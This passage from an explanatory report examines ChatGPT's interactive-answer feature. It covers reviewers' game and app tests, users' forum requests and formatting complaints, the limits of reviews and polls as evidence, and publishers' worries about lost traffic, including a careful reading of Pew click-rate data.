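- For a neon Snake with moving obstacles and power-ups, ChatGPT first gave Caddy the code instead of a game. It produced a playable version when she asked again.
- In a haunted version of Maze Muncher, the maze was supposed to change after every ten orbs she collected. It changed from the start, although she still enjoyed it.
- In a Space Invaders game where the player could negotiate with the aliens between rounds, she never got past the first level, so she couldn't tell whether the later choices worked.

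A version of Tetris that changed its rules after every cleared line did what she wanted.

The neon Snake game is weak evidence that GPT-6 doesn't use only ready-made components. ChatGPT evidently wrote code for the game before displaying it, so it may also write code for other games and use the components for simpler things such as tabs. But it may have run the code with a separate preview feature, so this one example doesn't settle the question.

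The broken coffee timer looks like an ordinary programming error, because ChatGPT also made Snake, which needs a working clock to move the snake at regular intervals. The outdated race calendar and the unsaved tasting notes are harder to fix with better programming alone, because the app would need to fetch new data by itself and save what the user enters.

Caddy's maze broke one of her rules and was still fun, but a similar error would matter more in a savings calculator. Neither writer reported checking whether a tool's results were correct. In November, Caddy tried six more tools, from holiday planners to moral dilemmas, for TechRadar's *ChatGPT can now build custom apps for you in seconds*, this time to see whether they were useful as well as entertaining. According to the headline, the results surprised her.

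Most of these requests were also explicitly for an app or a game. They test how well ChatGPT builds things, but most people will get interactive answers without asking for them. The request to plan a holiday in Goa is closest to ordinary use, because ChatGPT could have answered it with either text or tabs. To test how well the model chooses a format, a reviewer would need to ask it dozens of everyday questions, including many that need only a sentence, and count how often the format helped.

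### What did users want?

The most detailed posts on OpenAI's community forum came before the launch, so they show what people hoped for. One user, zitongzhang098, asked for an interactive workout plan that included a card for each exercise with boxes for weight and repetitions, a rest timer, a place to record pain and a comparison with earlier sessions. ChatGPT would then use these records to adjust the next plan.

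Pathak's brewing companion was very similar. It had a timer, adjustable values and a journal, and the timer and journal were the parts that failed. ChatGPT can now draw such a card, but the request was mainly for something that remembers what the user enters.

A smaller request, *Hierarchical / Collapsible Outline Mode for Long ChatGPT Responses*, dates from 31 May. The user complained that the main conclusions of long answers are buried in dense explanations, so people have to scroll through everything or ask for a summary. They wanted an outline with collapsible sections. The tabs in Intelligent UI partly meet this request.

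Other users had the opposite problem. In *Please Add an Option to Disable Automatic Canvas or Writing Blocks*, skyonlyone complained that ChatGPT put text in Canvas, its editing panel, or in special formats called writing blocks, even when told to answer as normal chat. The post asked OpenAI to let people decide whether Canvas opened automatically, not to remove it. Someone on the forum agreed that a switch could be convenient and promised to pass the feedback on.

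Another user then replied in Chinese that a setting to turn Canvas off already existed. This user missed Canvas, said OpenAI had stopped supporting it with GPT-5.5 in early June, and accused the company of answering only requests that suited its existing plans. The two users wanted nearly opposite things for their work on long texts, and an on/off switch would have satisfied both.

Neither complaint is about Intelligent UI, but the same issue has come up again since October. In *ChatGPT Review 2026*, Cochard (2026) calls the new widgets handy for a comparison table but "annoying when you just want text to copy". Tabs help some people skim a long answer, but someone who wants to paste that answer into an email may have to open each tab and copy its text separately. A clickable diagram won't paste as a paragraph.

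Cochard adds that few people know about the "Layout and visuals" setting. He also writes that "plenty of writers" go back to GPT-5.6 Sol when they dislike the tone, length or formatting of GPT-6's answers, but he gives no number. He runs an agency that sells ChatGPT services, so he may well know what customers complain about, but he also has a commercial interest in the product.

#### Complaints about a different interface

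Some complaints about ChatGPT's "new UI" concern the redesigned phone app, which OpenAI began rolling out in November, rather than Intelligent UI. Keverenge (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new mobile UI draws complaints over navigation, customization, and more* that users complained about navigation, cluttered chat histories, fewer ways to customise the app and trouble choosing a model. Some had no option to return to the old design. OpenAI acknowledged part of the feedback and hinted that it might bring back a dedicated new-chat button.

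These complaints are about the menus and buttons around a conversation, whereas Intelligent UI changes the answers within it. A person could therefore dislike the new app but love the calculators, or the reverse.

### How common are these views?

Forum posts and reviews, whether critical or favorable, can't show how many people hold an opinion. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so if only one in 10,000 disliked Intelligent UI, that would be more than 120,000 people, enough to fill a forum with complaints.

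The people who post are also not typical users. Someone who loses their notes has more reason to write about it than someone who gets a useful recipe, and a forum for feature requests attracts people who want something changed. Cochard similarly says that review sites mostly attract unhappy customers.

His review includes an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 from nine user reviews, which he chose because they were among the most detailed. The ones he quotes are from early June, four months before Intelligent UI came out, so they can't be praise for it.

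Android Authority polled readers of Pathak's article on whether they would replace some of their apps with the feature. The poll reached only people who chose to open a review of Intelligent UI headlined "it's not ready for prime time". A useful survey would need a random sample of ChatGPT users and a question about whether they had noticed the interactive answers. No such survey appears to exist, so the controlled studies of similar systems are still a better guide to what people prefer.

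### Why are publishers worried?

Two days after the launch, Karo Zieminski (2026) argued in *OpenAI Just Turned AI Answers Into Tools* that Intelligent UI could reduce visits to publishers' sites even if ChatGPT keeps naming its sources. Zieminski, who publishes a newsletter on Substack, likes the feature as a user.

The newsletter separates three ways a website can lose a visit. In link displacement, someone asks a chatbot and never reaches a search engine or website. In answer displacement, someone searches, but an AI summary gives them the answer before they open a result. In interface displacement, someone gets a tool that completes the task. They change the inputs, look at the result and leave.

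Suppose someone asks ChatGPT how many paid subscribers Substack writers gain in a month. ChatGPT could search for writers who have shared their numbers and answer in text with a link to each, and a few readers might click through and even subscribe. It could also put the numbers in a chart, but if the chart has no links, readers won't learn who did the reporting.

Karo concedes that a chart has room for a source link. The argument doesn't depend on citations disappearing, because readers can get what they came for from the chart without following the link. OpenAI could require a source link on every chart, which would give writers credit but not necessarily visitors.

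A weakness of the Substack example is that a text answer would cause much the same loss. If ChatGPT wrote that most writers gain 5 to 20 subscribers a month (an invented figure), readers would have little more reason to click than if it showed them a chart. By Karo's definitions, a chart that readers can't adjust is closer to answer displacement, which began long before October.

Intelligent UI probably adds most to the problem for websites that mainly attract visitors with a tool. A calculator inside ChatGPT is a good substitute for a website's mortgage calculator, whereas a paragraph of text never was, because people want to try several deposits and interest rates. Southern raised the same possibility about Google's generated interfaces. Recipe sites could be affected too, if ChatGPT can adjust the quantities for any number of guests.

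Pathak's Formula 1 app, by contrast, left out so much that he had to go to the official website for both the schedule and the standings. An interactive answer can therefore send people to its sources when it is incomplete or goes out of date quickly. Publishers can't rely on those visits, though, because OpenAI has good reason to fix these faults.

#### What do the Pew figures show?

Karo supports the argument with a Pew Research Center study of the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to Google results pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits with a summary.

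1,000 visits led to about 80 clicks on search results when there was a summary and 150 when there wasn't, a difference of almost half. The summaries may not have caused all of that difference, because Google didn't choose at random which searches got one. People may click less often after the kinds of search that tend to get summaries, even when no summary appears.

Click rates could differ in this way even if summaries had no effect. Suppose people click a result after 8% of factual questions and 22% of other searches, whether or not they see a summary. If Google shows summaries only for factual questions, and the searches without one are an even mix of factual questions and others, the click rate would be exactly 8% for searches with a summary and 15% for those without.

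Showing an answer probably does reduce clicks somewhat, because someone who has read it has less reason to open a page. Pew's comparison can't separate that effect from differences between the searches, and Karo says the data show only a correlation and provide no evidence about Intelligent UI.

The study is also a poor match for ChatGPT because its data are from 19 months before the October release and cover summaries shown above ordinary search results. ChatGPT answers have no such results below them, so the fall from 15% to 8% has no direct equivalent. The 1% figure is more relevant because it concerns links inside an AI-written answer, but chatbot users may be more or less willing to click than Google users.

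Publishers could compare the number of visitors from ChatGPT before and after 7 October. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because OpenAI changed the model at the same time as the interface, and GPT-6 may search for different pages or cite fewer of them. A better test would show some people a text answer and others an interactive answer to the same question, with the same sources, and count the clicks on each source.
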